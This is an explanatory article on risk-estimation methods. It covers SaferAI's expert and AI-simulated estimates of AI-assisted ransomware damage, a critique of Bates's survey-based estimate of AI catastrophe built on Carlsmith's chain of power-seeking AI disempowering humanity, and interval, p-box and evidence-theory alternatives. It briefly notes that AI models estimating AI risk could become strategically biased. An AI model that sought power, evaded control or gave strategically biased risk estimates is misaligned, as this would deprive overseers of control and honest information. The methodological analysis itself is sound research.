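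Nobody keeps a count of ransomware groups, so the analysts started from a rough total. They assumed that about 700 criminal "affiliates" rent ransomware from its developers, and that 200 of these are groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of the 200 attack companies of the relevant size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten groups. Less generous assumptions gave a 5th percentile of 1, and more generous ones gave a 95th percentile of 40. Sources conflicted on the share of groups that both steal and encrypt data, and the analysts took the figure that was easiest to use.

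They estimated the number of attempts in two ways. The working time of a ten-person group would allow about 150 attempts a year, while records of successful attacks implied about 350. They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of its steps. The analysts divided the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimated the chance that each step would succeed if the previous one had succeeded. The most likely baseline values were 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining administrator rights, 65% for spreading through the network, 80% for deploying the ransomware and about 30% for getting paid. These multiply to about 3%, leaving out a few steps that rarely fail.

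An outside expert reviewed each baseline. To test this kind of review, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, including three that they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The reviewer objected to all three, but knew in advance that some values might be false. In one of the three, they had raised the chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, and the reviewer commented only that the estimates felt a little high. Reviewers who start from someone else's number may correct it too little.

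### From test scores to attacks

The two hacking tests are Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies paid people to report. The analysts linked each uncertain factor to one of the tests. They then asked experts to imagine an AI system that could reliably solve a particular task, meaning more than nine times out of ten, but no harder one. The experts estimated the factor for attackers with unrestricted access to that system. With ten factors and five tasks per test, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, and the IDEA protocol requires four numbers for every estimate.

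AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the analysts needed a rule to convert a system's score into the hardest task it could solve. On BountyBench, the best system they knew of had solved five tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so the analysts treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had failed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder ones. The calculation treats the converted level as certain, so the final distributions leave out uncertainty about the conversion.

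The tests also provide little evidence about some parts of an attack. Neither covers persuasion, and many of the experts found it hard to judge from a hacking test whether AI would help criminals negotiate a ransom.

### Turning the answers into distributions

For probabilities, the analysts fitted a Beta distribution to each expert's answers. For quantities such as the number of groups, they used the *PERT distribution*, a Beta distribution stretched between a lowest and a highest possible value. Its mean is

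mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the lowest possible number of groups were 1, the most likely 10 and the highest 40, the mean would be 13.5. The analysts treated experts' ranges as percentiles, not absolute limits, so the fitted limits can lie outside those ranges. But every PERT distribution has an upper limit, above which the probability is zero. A PERT distribution with the same mode, 5th percentile and 95th percentile as the number of groups in the hypothetical attack model would have an upper limit of about 110 groups, while the lognormal distribution gives a 0.5% chance of more than 110. The difference is small here, but it matters more for a factor such as damage, where extreme values can make up much of the mean.

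The simulation picks one expert at random, draws all the factors from that expert's distributions, multiplies them, and repeats. Suppose two experts estimate the inputs of the hypothetical attack model. A sceptic expects 10 groups, 0.25 attempts per group and a success rate of 0.0005, which gives 0.00125 attacks a year. A worried expert expects 40 groups, 1 attempt per group and a success rate of 0.002, which gives 0.08. The average of the two results is 0.041. If the simulation instead drew each input from either expert at random, it would often mix their views, and the mean would fall to 0.020. Keeping each expert's answers together preserves the correlation between them, since someone who expects AI to help attackers in one way usually expects it to help in others.

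This captures dependence between experts' views, but not dependence within one expert's uncertainty. An expert who is unsure how useful AI is to attackers may underestimate every factor at once, but the simulation draws that expert's factors separately, which can make the mean too low. Fixing the AI's test score removes some of this dependence, but probably not all. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. Jackson and colleagues add that AI skills tend to improve together, so a system good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

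### Nine experts and one scenario

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Experienced forecasters led an online workshop between the two rounds of estimates.

Some of the experts' disagreements were about crime more than about AI, so a better test of AI's hacking ability would not settle them. One was about the number of groups. Some experts argued that technical skill is not the main barrier to entry, because new affiliates need a reputation, and the ransomware developer LockBit had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code that is freely available. Another disagreement was about the number of attempts. The experts agreed that AI could save a lot of technical work, but some doubted that groups would want to attack more often, because this could attract the police.

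The analysts also checked whether experts were less sure when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between how far the best guess was from the group's mean and how wide the stated range was. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. An expert at the high end gave wider ranges the further they were from the group, while at the low end the width of the range had almost nothing to do with disagreement. This suggests that the same width meant different things from different experts. It doesn't measure calibration, since the whole group could be wrong and an outlier could have good reasons for confidence.

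A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert's estimate for a factor was a third of the baseline when AI was included, and another expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI on one factor. With only nine experts, each provides a ninth of the simulated results, so one unusual set of answers can noticeably change the mean.

### Simulated experts

Studying one scenario took so much of the experts' time that SaferAI used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight. The model simulated five experts, including a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values. SaferAI also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare their estimates with those of the human experts.

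| | Simulated experts compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of attack steps | Within 6% on average, never more than 15% apart |
| Quantities, such as groups or damage | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Spread between experts | Smaller |
| Increase in total risk due to AI | Much smaller, in places by more than a factor of ten |

The close match on probabilities is weaker evidence than it looks because several baselines were already above 60%, which left little room for disagreement about how far AI could raise them. Quantities have no such ceiling, and errors in them multiply. If estimates of groups, attempts and damage were each 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower.

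The smaller spread may not reflect better knowledge either. Five roles played by one AI model share its training, so they may also share its errors. Jackson and colleagues also raise a concern about circularity, because the estimates of AI's dangers come from the same kind of system whose dangers are being estimated. As such systems become more capable, their answers could become strategically biased.

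The simulated experts' narrow ranges also affected whether AI appeared to raise or lower risk. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected damage was lower with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. This was partly because the simulated experts thought current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the mean of a skewed distribution even if its median stays the same. In the hypothetical attack model, reducing the error factor for the chance of success from 10 to 3 would cut the mean chance from 0.0027 to about 0.00125. A reader could easily mistake this change in stated confidence for a benefit of AI.

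### Uncertainty grows with capability

The human experts became less certain as the assumed AI became more capable. Their distribution for total damage had a heavier tail at the October 2025 level than at the baseline, and a heavier one still at the saturated level. At both levels with AI, the mean lay above the 75th percentile, so a minority of very high results accounted for much of the mean. The experts' growing uncertainty makes sense, because they had some experience of AI in 2025 but had never seen a system that could solve every task.

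For quantities, the experts also disagreed more with one another as the tasks became harder. For probabilities they did not, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed 1. The simulated experts showed no steady increase in uncertainty, and were most certain about the October 2025 level. The eight scenarios that rely on them may therefore understate how little anyone knows about the effects of more capable AI. (All four factors contributed to the uncertainty in total damage, and no single one explained most of it.)

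### What the final distribution leaves out

The result for each scenario is a distribution over the *expected* yearly damage, meaning the average over many imagined years. Murray and colleagues use one simulation loop, which draws values for the factors and calculates the expected damage from them. This is the outer loop of a nested simulation. They mention the nested method but left out the inner loop to keep their first version simple.

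The distribution therefore describes experts' uncertainty about the average damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. Suppose that the expected damage is $100 million a year, which is a single point on SaferAI's curve. This could come from about 1,000 attacks a year that cost $100,000 each, in which case the total would be within about 6% of $100 million in 95% of years. It could also come from one $10 billion attack per century, in which case there would be no damage in 99% of years.

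The missing randomness matters little for ransomware against small companies, because such attacks are frequent and their costs are moderate. It matters much more for the scenario in which attackers cut off power to about a million customers of a large American utility. Murray and colleagues say their method can support statements such as 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. In their abstract, they also mention the probability that annual damage exceeds a given amount, but the method cannot provide this without the inner loop.

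SaferAI's analysts also think the method probably underestimates risk where rare, very costly attacks cause much of the damage. A correct average includes those attacks, but experts find it hard to allow for them by intuition. If one attack in 10,000 costs $1 billion and the rest cost $100,000 each, the average is about $200,000. An expert who thought only of ordinary attacks would estimate $100,000, half the true average, and might give a narrow range around it. The analysts recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

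Other simplifications bias the estimates in different directions. The models assume that defenders don't improve in response to AI and that attackers can get around any safeguards, which may make the risk look too high. But the nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, and participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that many current models of this kind are in effect lower bounds on total risk. Nobody can yet say which errors are larger, because there is little reliable data on real attacks to compare the results with.

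The analysts advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and describe the results as illustrations rather than forecasts. They consider the models more useful for comparisons, such as which scenarios AI makes worse. Comparisons also need care because narrower ranges alone can make AI appear to reduce risk.

### The capability levels are out of date

AI's performance on these tests was already rising quickly when SaferAI ran its simulations. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and by October Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the tasks it attempted. The best BountyBench result in the study was 12.5%, which the analysts thought was below the state of the art because the public leaderboard lacked newer systems.

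After another year of rapid progress, the study's "state of the art" no longer describes the best AI available to attackers. At least on Cybench, the strongest current systems are probably closer to the saturated level, which was hypothetical in 2025. If so, the relevant estimates are the ones the human experts were least certain about. Those experts were guessing about systems they had never used, so asking them again now could reduce some of that uncertainty.

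Saturation also hides differences between AI systems. Once several systems solve every task, the risk models assign them all the same expected damage, even if one is much better at real attacks. SaferAI chose these two tests partly because no system was close to a perfect score. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues described saturation as a growing problem for AI tests in general.

An AI system could solve every Cybench task but fail many BountyBench tasks, which would put it between the study's second and third levels. The human experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench than with Cybench, so a perfect Cybench score alone would not justify using the saturated estimate.

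## Does multiplying uncertain probabilities make AI catastrophe less likely?

Nobody has records of AI takeovers, so some estimates break the event into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that six things will all happen by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion, and that can plan and understand how to gain power.
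2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and have a large impact, such as more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
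6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying these probabilities gave about 5%, an estimate he raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

Later that year Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that people who multiply single numbers in this way overestimate the risk because they ignore how uncertain each number is. Bates (2022) put the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI at 1.6%, almost ten times lower than most experts' estimates. The essay was among the winners of a contest that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, ran to test its own views on AI. Schukraft (2023) cautions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that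 the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays.

### A method from the Fermi paradox

Bates took the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that the galaxy has so many stars that other civilisations seem bound to exist, yet nobody has seen any. Researchers often estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the share of habitable planets that have life.

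In a simplified example, nine factors multiply to give the probability that a civilisation arises at a given star, and each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value, 0.1, for all nine gives a probability of one in a billion. With 100 billion stars, that makes 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if a simulation draws each factor at random from its range, 21% of simulated galaxies are empty. The mean number of civilisations is still 100, but the median is only about 9, because a few small factors can make the whole product small.

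Sandberg and colleagues applied this idea to published estimates. They picked one published value at random for each factor in the Drake equation, multiplied the values and repeated this many times. The resulting "synthetic" estimates had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, but 30% of them were below one. Someone who takes the literature seriously should therefore not be very surprised if the galaxy is empty.

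### Bates's survey

Bates surveyed 42 readers of three websites where AI risk is a common topic, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates adapted Carlsmith's steps for the questions, adding one to exclude deliberate misuse. Respondents answered on the assumption that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with human-level abilities across a wide range of tasks. In the table, "aligned" means that a system's aims match those its developers intended.

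| Step, assuming the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the opportunity to cause great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| AGI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
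| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct estimate of the whole risk | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates made each synthetic estimate by drawing one answer to each of the six questions at random, usually from several different people, and multiplying the answers. Across 5,000 such estimates, the geometric mean of odds was 1.6% and the arithmetic mean was about 9.7%. About half of the estimates were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. Bates considered this spread more important than the 1.6% and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

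When probability estimates are multiplied, a high one cannot make up for a low one. Four estimates of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth estimate of 100% leaves the total at 1.3%. Bates thinks people miss this because they expect high and low estimates to cancel out.

### What spread does to a product

Low factors pull most products down, but this does not necessarily reduce the overall probability of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each step is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9.

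| Assumption about the two factors | Possible products | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both known to be 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each 0.1 or 0.9, independently | 0.01, 0.09 or 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Both 0.1 or both 0.9 | 0.01 or 0.81 | Anywhere from 0.01 to 0.81 | 0.41 |
| One 0.1 and the other 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In the second row, the product is 0.09 half of the time and each of the other values a quarter of the time. Compared with the first row, the median has fallen by almost two-thirds but the mean has not changed. The general rule is

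E(xy) = E(x) E(y) + cov(x, y)

where E is the mean and the covariance, cov(x, y), measures how far the two factors rise and fall together. For independent factors it is zero, so spread alone cannot change the mean. In the third row it is 0.16, which raises the mean to 0.41. Uncertainty about factors that move together therefore makes catastrophe more likely.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* explains why spread changed the answer to the Fermi paradox even though it leaves the mean unchanged. The chance that we are alone depends on how much of the distribution lies near zero, and spread increases that share. The probability of an AI catastrophe is the mean of the distribution, so spread does not change it.

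A coin toss illustrates the difference. Bates quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagines that God tosses a coin and creates 10 billion civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The sky has a 50% chance of being empty, and the mean of 5 billion civilisations is useless for predicting whether it will be. If the coin instead set the risk of an AI catastrophe at either 0% or 20%, the probability of catastrophe would be 10%, which is the mean of the two risks.

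### Which average is the probability of catastrophe?

If the 5,000 combinations describe worlds we might be in, the risk is the arithmetic mean of their risks, 9.7%. The same reasoning applies when one of two experts has the correct model and nobody knows which. In that case the risk can't be as low as 1.6%, because the 5% of combinations with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points by themselves.

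The estimate falls from 18.7% to 1.6% because the type of average changes, not because uncertainty is taken into account. The 18.7% is the product of six geometric means of odds, one for each step. When Bates multiplied the arithmetic means of the steps instead, the result was 9.7%, practically the same as the mean of the 5,000 combinations, as the covariance rule predicts for answers drawn independently. The rest of the fall, from 9.7% to 1.6%, comes from summarising the combinations with a geometric mean.

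Bates weakly defended the geometric mean of odds as a reasonable default for pooling forecasts, but came to doubt that there was a principled reason to prefer either average here. In the comments on Schukraft's announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman called the geometric mean irrelevant and said the headline should have been 9.7%. The forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla disagreed, because the geometric mean of odds has performed best in predicting complex events. But that record comes from pooling different people's forecasts of the same event, and most of Bates's 5,000 combinations are not anybody's forecast.

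### Mixing answers from different people

Sevilla thought the core problem was that Bates treated the answers to the six questions as independent. Suppose only two people respond, an optimist who answers 20% to every question and a pessimist who answers 90%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 0.006% and 53%, with a mean of 27%. If a program instead draws each answer at random from either person, the mean falls to 2.8%. Of the 64 possible combinations, 62 mix the two people's answers and match neither one's view.

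Bates's survey shows signs of the same effect. By Bates's count, 19 answers were below 10%, and they came from only ten people, three of whom gave ten of the 19. Fewer than a quarter of respondents gave any such answer, but more than a third of the random combinations would contain one, because mixing spreads the answers of a few consistent optimists across many combinations.

When a commenter suggested comparing the combinations with the respondents' own totals, Bates did the calculation.

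| What Bates averaged | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations of answers | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Products of each respondent's own answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Apart from a small effect of missing answers, the rows differ because the second calculation breaks the link between each person's answers, which cuts the arithmetic mean by almost half. Bates replied that an error of about 50% is tolerable in an analysis of uncertainty that spans orders of magnitude, and that the correlations mostly involved one step, the difficulty of alignment. This is a fair defence of the claim that the distribution is skewed, but it is less convincing for the headline, since the contest asked whether the probability should change, and halving it would be a large change. The essay calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

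Carlsmith's own multiplication does not require the steps to be independent, because each probability takes the earlier steps as given. In the third row of the two-factor table, the first step has a probability of 0.5. If it happens, there is a 90% chance that both factors are high, so the probability of the second step rises to

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Multiplying 0.5 by 0.82 gives the correct mean, 0.41. A forecaster who forgot to update and gave the second step 0.5 would get 0.25. An analyst assumes independence only when they put a separate distribution on each step and draw from them separately.

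Respondents may not have updated enough between questions. If they had, and if the six steps covered every way the catastrophe could happen, each person's product should have matched their direct estimate. The geometric mean of odds was 23.2% for the direct estimates, ten times the 2.3% for the products. Bates considered the survey answers consistent because he compared 23.2% with 18.7%, the product of the average answers, instead of with the individuals' products.

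The survey doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth. Bates would say that people's direct estimates are too high because they have poor intuitions about long chains. But people may also have given a low probability to each step without really imagining that the earlier ones had happened, or they may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't follow the chain. Sevilla prefers to pool each forecaster's total, but this doesn't show which figure is closer either, because it gives 2.3% or 23.2% depending on which total the analyst uses.

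### Disagreement between people and uncertainty about the world

Two hypothetical survey respondents both give humanity a 50% chance of being able to contain a hostile AI. One thinks the outcome would depend on luck at the time. The other thinks containment is either almost certain to work or almost certain to fail, depending on facts about computer security that nobody has yet established. Only the second thinks the world is either high-risk or low-risk, but both give the same answer when a survey asks for one number.

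Bates's distribution therefore measures how much respondents disagree. If all 42 had given identical answers, it would have had no spread, however little they knew. Bates came close to this case in one check, which replaced the survey answers with Carlsmith's original numbers, varied by at most 1%. The combinations clustered tightly around Carlsmith's estimate. Bates offered this as evidence that the method doesn't create skewed results by itself, but it also shows that the method cannot detect uncertainty that everyone shares.

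Bates acknowledged much of this in the essay, calling the 1.6% the belief of a particular community and the reliance on a survey the weakest part of the argument. Some respondents had said that a single number could not express their views, because they thought a probability was either high or low but not in between.

In discussion, Bates defended the idea of separate worlds with the example of a house that seems to have a 10% risk of fire each year. A builder then tells the owner that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% risk and other houses a 1% risk. The two descriptions are consistent if there is about an 18% chance that Smith wired the house. But the second is more useful, because the owner can find out whether Smith did the wiring and either rewire the house or stop worrying.

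The example works because the wiring is a fact about the house, and each risk is how often houses with one kind of wiring catch fire. For AI, the corresponding fact might be whether current training methods tend to produce systems that seek power. An analyst could ask experts how likely that is, and how high the risk would be in each case. Bates did not ask this in the survey, so the finding that half of the combinations are below 3% does not mean there is a 50% chance that we live in a low-risk world.

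### One chain or several routes

A chain of six steps assumes that a catastrophe needs all of them. Some researchers, including Nate Soares, think it is closer to the truth that humanity must get several things right and that failing at any one of them leads to disaster. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* points out that uncertainty has the opposite effect on the median in that case.

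In the two-factor example, suppose that humanity survives only if two safeguards both work, and that each one's probability of working is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the two are independent, the probability of survival has a mean of 0.25 and a median of 0.09, so the risk of catastrophe has a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.91. If both probabilities were known to be 0.5, the risk would be 0.75, so an analyst who reported medians would now conclude that uncertainty makes the world more dangerous. The conclusion changes because the example reflects a different belief about how catastrophes happen, whereas rewording the same six steps in the negative would change nothing.

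Bates replied that an extensive search had found only one model with probabilities, Carlsmith's, apart from ten reviews that gave new numbers for the same steps, and that people who believe in several routes should publish their own model so that others can test it. Bates also merged some of Carlsmith's steps, leaving four, which made very low overall probabilities somewhat less common but barely changed the geometric mean. However, this checks only the effect of a shorter chain, and a model with additional routes could give a much higher risk. For example, Bates notes that Carlsmith's chain considers only one AGI, so it describes the situation badly if containing the first does not guarantee containing the next.

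Model uncertainty can also lower the estimated risk. Bates later built a version of the model in which researchers might solve the alignment problem before a catastrophe could happen. Using average survey probabilities, this structural change reduced the estimated risk from 9.8% to 6.7%, whereas the spread in the original essay did not change the mean.

### The Analytica model

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, built in Analytica, a program that displays models as diagrams. The model is part of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, which Bates had expected to produce better numbers than the survey. Users can enter their own probabilities for the six steps or use those of experts Open Philanthropy had asked to review Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median overall estimate was 9.15%.

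The model can also treat the reviewers' answers to each question as a sample and fit a second-order distribution to them. It uses the *logit-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the odds is normally distributed, so the probability stays between 0 and 1. For the whole chain, half of the resulting distribution lies below 1%, and a tenth lies above 15%.

The modellers then repeated Bates's experiment in a more controlled way. They started with Carlsmith's probabilities, which give a 5% risk, and gradually widened the distribution around each one. The median risk fell to about 0.75%, but the mean fell only slightly. The mean changed because they held the median of each input fixed, and widening a logit-normal distribution around a fixed median can shift its mean. Holding the input means fixed would have kept the overall mean constant.

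The distributions added almost nothing for readers who wanted only the probability of catastrophe. They were more useful for showing where experts disagree. The reviewers' probabilities that such AI systems would be possible in time were spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, but the reviewers agreed that losing power permanently would almost certainly be an existential catastrophe. The width of a distribution also indicates how far new information might move an estimate.

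A distribution over a single person's estimate is harder to interpret. The modellers note that it means the person is unsure of their own degree of belief, and they suggest using the mean when making decisions.

Like Bates's simulation, the Analytica model has no correlations between the six steps, so its stable mean is partly a result of how the modellers built it. If optimism about one step tends to go with optimism about the others, widening the distributions should raise the mean, as in the two-factor example. The model addresses one problem that Bates left aside, by letting users give weight to arguments from outside the chain, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe. Participants in a later workshop suggested giving such arguments as much weight as the chain itself. They also thought that Carlsmith's structure was biased towards optimism, but that simply reversing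 it would bias it towards pessimism.

### How much of Bates's claim survives

Bates was right that a product of several uncertain and roughly independent probabilities has a skewed distribution. Most of the distribution lies below the mean, and a minority of high values contributes much of that mean. Someone who hears "10%" may therefore be wrong to picture a moderately dangerous world. The hypothetical attack model's distribution is skewed in the same way, with a 79% chance that the true rate is below the mean.

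The claim that the risk is probably below 3% is less well supported, even as a description of the survey. Only about half of the combinations in the main analysis fell below 3%. The share was 35% to 40% when Bates used only the self-described experts' answers, or used the numbers from Carlsmith and his reviewers, adjusted to fit the contest's question. Removing the most extreme answers from the full survey raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%.

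The 1.6% figure is not a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The same survey gives 9.7% if the answers to different questions are independent and 17.3% if each person's answers are kept together. Neither figure is firm evidence about the real risk, because both come from 42 volunteers in 2022 and assume a single chain of events.

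## What can replace probability when ignorance dominates?

Monte Carlo simulation needs a probability distribution for every input, even when the analyst knows only the lowest and highest possible values. Analysts traditionally choose the uniform distribution in that case, which treats all values in the range as equally likely. Laplace justified this with the *principle of insufficient reason*, which holds that someone with no reason to favour any value should favour none. *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability* (Ferson and Ginzburg, 1996) objects that nested simulations often rest on assumptions that nobody can justify. In Ferson and Ginzburg's view, a uniform distribution adds information that the analyst doesn't have.

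*What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (Ferson 1996) makes the same case with a small puzzle. The task is to find the product of two numbers when all anyone knows is that one is between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other is between 0.3 and 0.5. Of 55 risk analysts who answered on a mailing list, about two-thirds said only that the product is between 0.06 and 0.2. Almost a third proposed a distribution, usually by simulating two independent uniform inputs. That simulation gives only a 2.6% chance that the product is above 0.18, but nothing in the puzzle makes it unlikely that both numbers are at the top of their ranges.

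The probabilities that a uniform distribution gives also depend on how the analyst expresses the quantity. Suppose an analyst claims to know only that the chance of success in the hypothetical attack model is between 0.0001 and 0.01. A uniform distribution over the chance gives a 91% probability that it is above 0.001, while a uniform distribution over its logarithm gives 50%. If the analyst instead uses the average number of attempts per success, which ranges from 100 to 10,000, a uniform distribution gives 9%.

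### Intervals

*Interval arithmetic* uses only the lowest and highest values. Multiplying the 5th percentiles of the inputs to the attack model gives a lowest rate of 6.7 × 0.25 × 0.0001 = 0.00017 attacks a year. The 95th percentiles give a highest rate of 0.6, as before. The highest rate is 3,600 times the lowest, compared with only about 200 times for the simulated 90% range with independent inputs.

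The interval is still not a guarantee. Interval arithmetic gives sure bounds only if no input can leave its range, and each of the three inputs here has a 10% chance of doing so. If the inputs are independent, the rate falls inside the interval with 99% probability. If the analyst knows nothing about how they depend on one another, that probability is only known to be at least 70%, because the inputs might never leave their ranges at the same time. Sure bounds would need true limits, and it is hard to set a true limit on the number of capable groups without making it so high that the result is useless.

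Intervals can also mislead when the same input appears twice in a calculation. A safeguard that halves the chance of success also halves the attack rate, whatever the number of groups. But if an analyst calculates the rates with and without the safeguard separately and subtracts one interval from the other, the result ranges from a reduction of 0.6 to an increase of 0.3. The subtraction allows for many groups in one case and few in the other, although the groups are the same in both. Rearranging the formula so that each input appears only once fixes this.

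### Probability boxes

An analyst usually knows more than a range but less than a full distribution. A *probability box*, or *p-box*, represents this partial knowledge as two bounds on a cumulative distribution, the curve that gives the probability of each value or less. If only the minimum and maximum are known, the curve could be anywhere in a rectangle between them. Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya show in *Whereof one cannot speak* how further facts narrow the box. A known median fixes one point on the curve. A known mean limits how much probability can be far from it. If the chance of success is between 0.0001 and 0.01 and has a mean of 0.0027, the probability that it exceeds 0.005 is at most 53%. At that limit, 53% of the probability is just above 0.005 and the rest is at 0.0001, and moving any more above 0.005 would raise the mean past 0.0027.

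Knowing the shape of the distribution helps too. Suppose again that the chance of success varies between attempts, this time following a lognormal distribution. The analyst is confident only that the median is between 0.0005 and 0.002 and the error factor is between 5 and 20. The p-box is the region covered by all lognormal distributions within these ranges, and its edges come from the four combinations of the ranges' endpoints.

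| Chance of success per attempt | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.000025 | 0.0004 |
| Median | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| 95th percentile | 0.0025 | 0.04 |

The *width* of the box, from the lower to the upper bound in each row, represents ignorance. Its *slope*, from the first row to the last, represents variation between attempts. More data on the same targets would bring the two bounds together but would not remove the slope, because targets differ. The box also shows that the share of attempts with a chance of success above 0.01 is between 0.1% and 19%.

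P-boxes can also carry uncertainty through a model without assuming that the inputs are independent. In the attack model with its original lognormal inputs, the analyst chooses a threshold for each input so that the probabilities of exceeding the three thresholds add up to 5%. The rate can exceed the product of the thresholds only if at least one input exceeds its own threshold, and the probability of that is at most 5% however the inputs are related. The thresholds with the smallest product are about 89 groups, 1.4 attempts per group and a 0.014 chance of success, which the inputs have probabilities of 1.3%, 0.7% and 3.0% of exceeding. Their product is 1.7, so the 95th percentile of the rate is at most 1.7 attacks a year. That percentile was 0.14 with independent inputs and 0.6 with fully dependent ones.

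Full dependence is not always the worst case. In Ferson's example, the product of two lognormal quantities has a 6.5% chance of exceeding 14 if the two are independent. Strong positive dependence roughly doubles that chance, but the true upper bound is 25%. Trying every correlation would not reveal that bound, because correlation describes only one simple kind of dependence.

### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

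*Evidence theory*, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets an analyst give weight to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, imagine a system failure caused by one of three components. An expert gives the first component a probability of 0.3 and knows nothing about the other two. The principle of insufficient reason would give them 0.35 each, whereas evidence theory assigns 0.7 to "one of the other two".

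Lohn applies the theory to AI catastrophe. An expert's view becomes a triplet [C, N, I], where C is the weight of evidence for a catastrophe, N is the weight of evidence against it and I is ignorance. The three add up to one, and

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

For the half-seen die, the triplet for a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], so Belief is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6. Belief in a claim and Belief in its opposite need not add up to one. For example, if a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone, Belief in the accused's guilt is 80% but Belief in their innocence is zero, because an unreliable witness may still happen to be right.

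Lohn converts a triplet to a probability with the formula C / (C + N), so very different states of knowledge can give the same number. Both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] give 0.25. The first expert claims to have all the relevant evidence, most of it against a catastrophe, so Plausibility is only 0.25. The second has almost no evidence in either direction, so Belief is 0.001 and Plausibility is 0.997. Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned forecasters, whose probabilities were 0.001 and 0.25, could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and disagree only about the case against it. Judging by the arguments the two groups gave, he thinks their Beliefs probably did differ.

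The formula oddly gives a 100% probability of catastrophe when an expert has a tiny amount of evidence for it and none against it, as in [0.001, 0, 0.999]. Another rule divides ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which would turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into a probability of about 0.5 instead of 0.25. Evidence theory therefore still requires the choice that made the uniform distribution controversial, but only when someone asks for a probability.

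### Two experts at 15% and 20%

Lohn takes two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence is evidence against a catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies the weights in pairs:

both for: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03

both against: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

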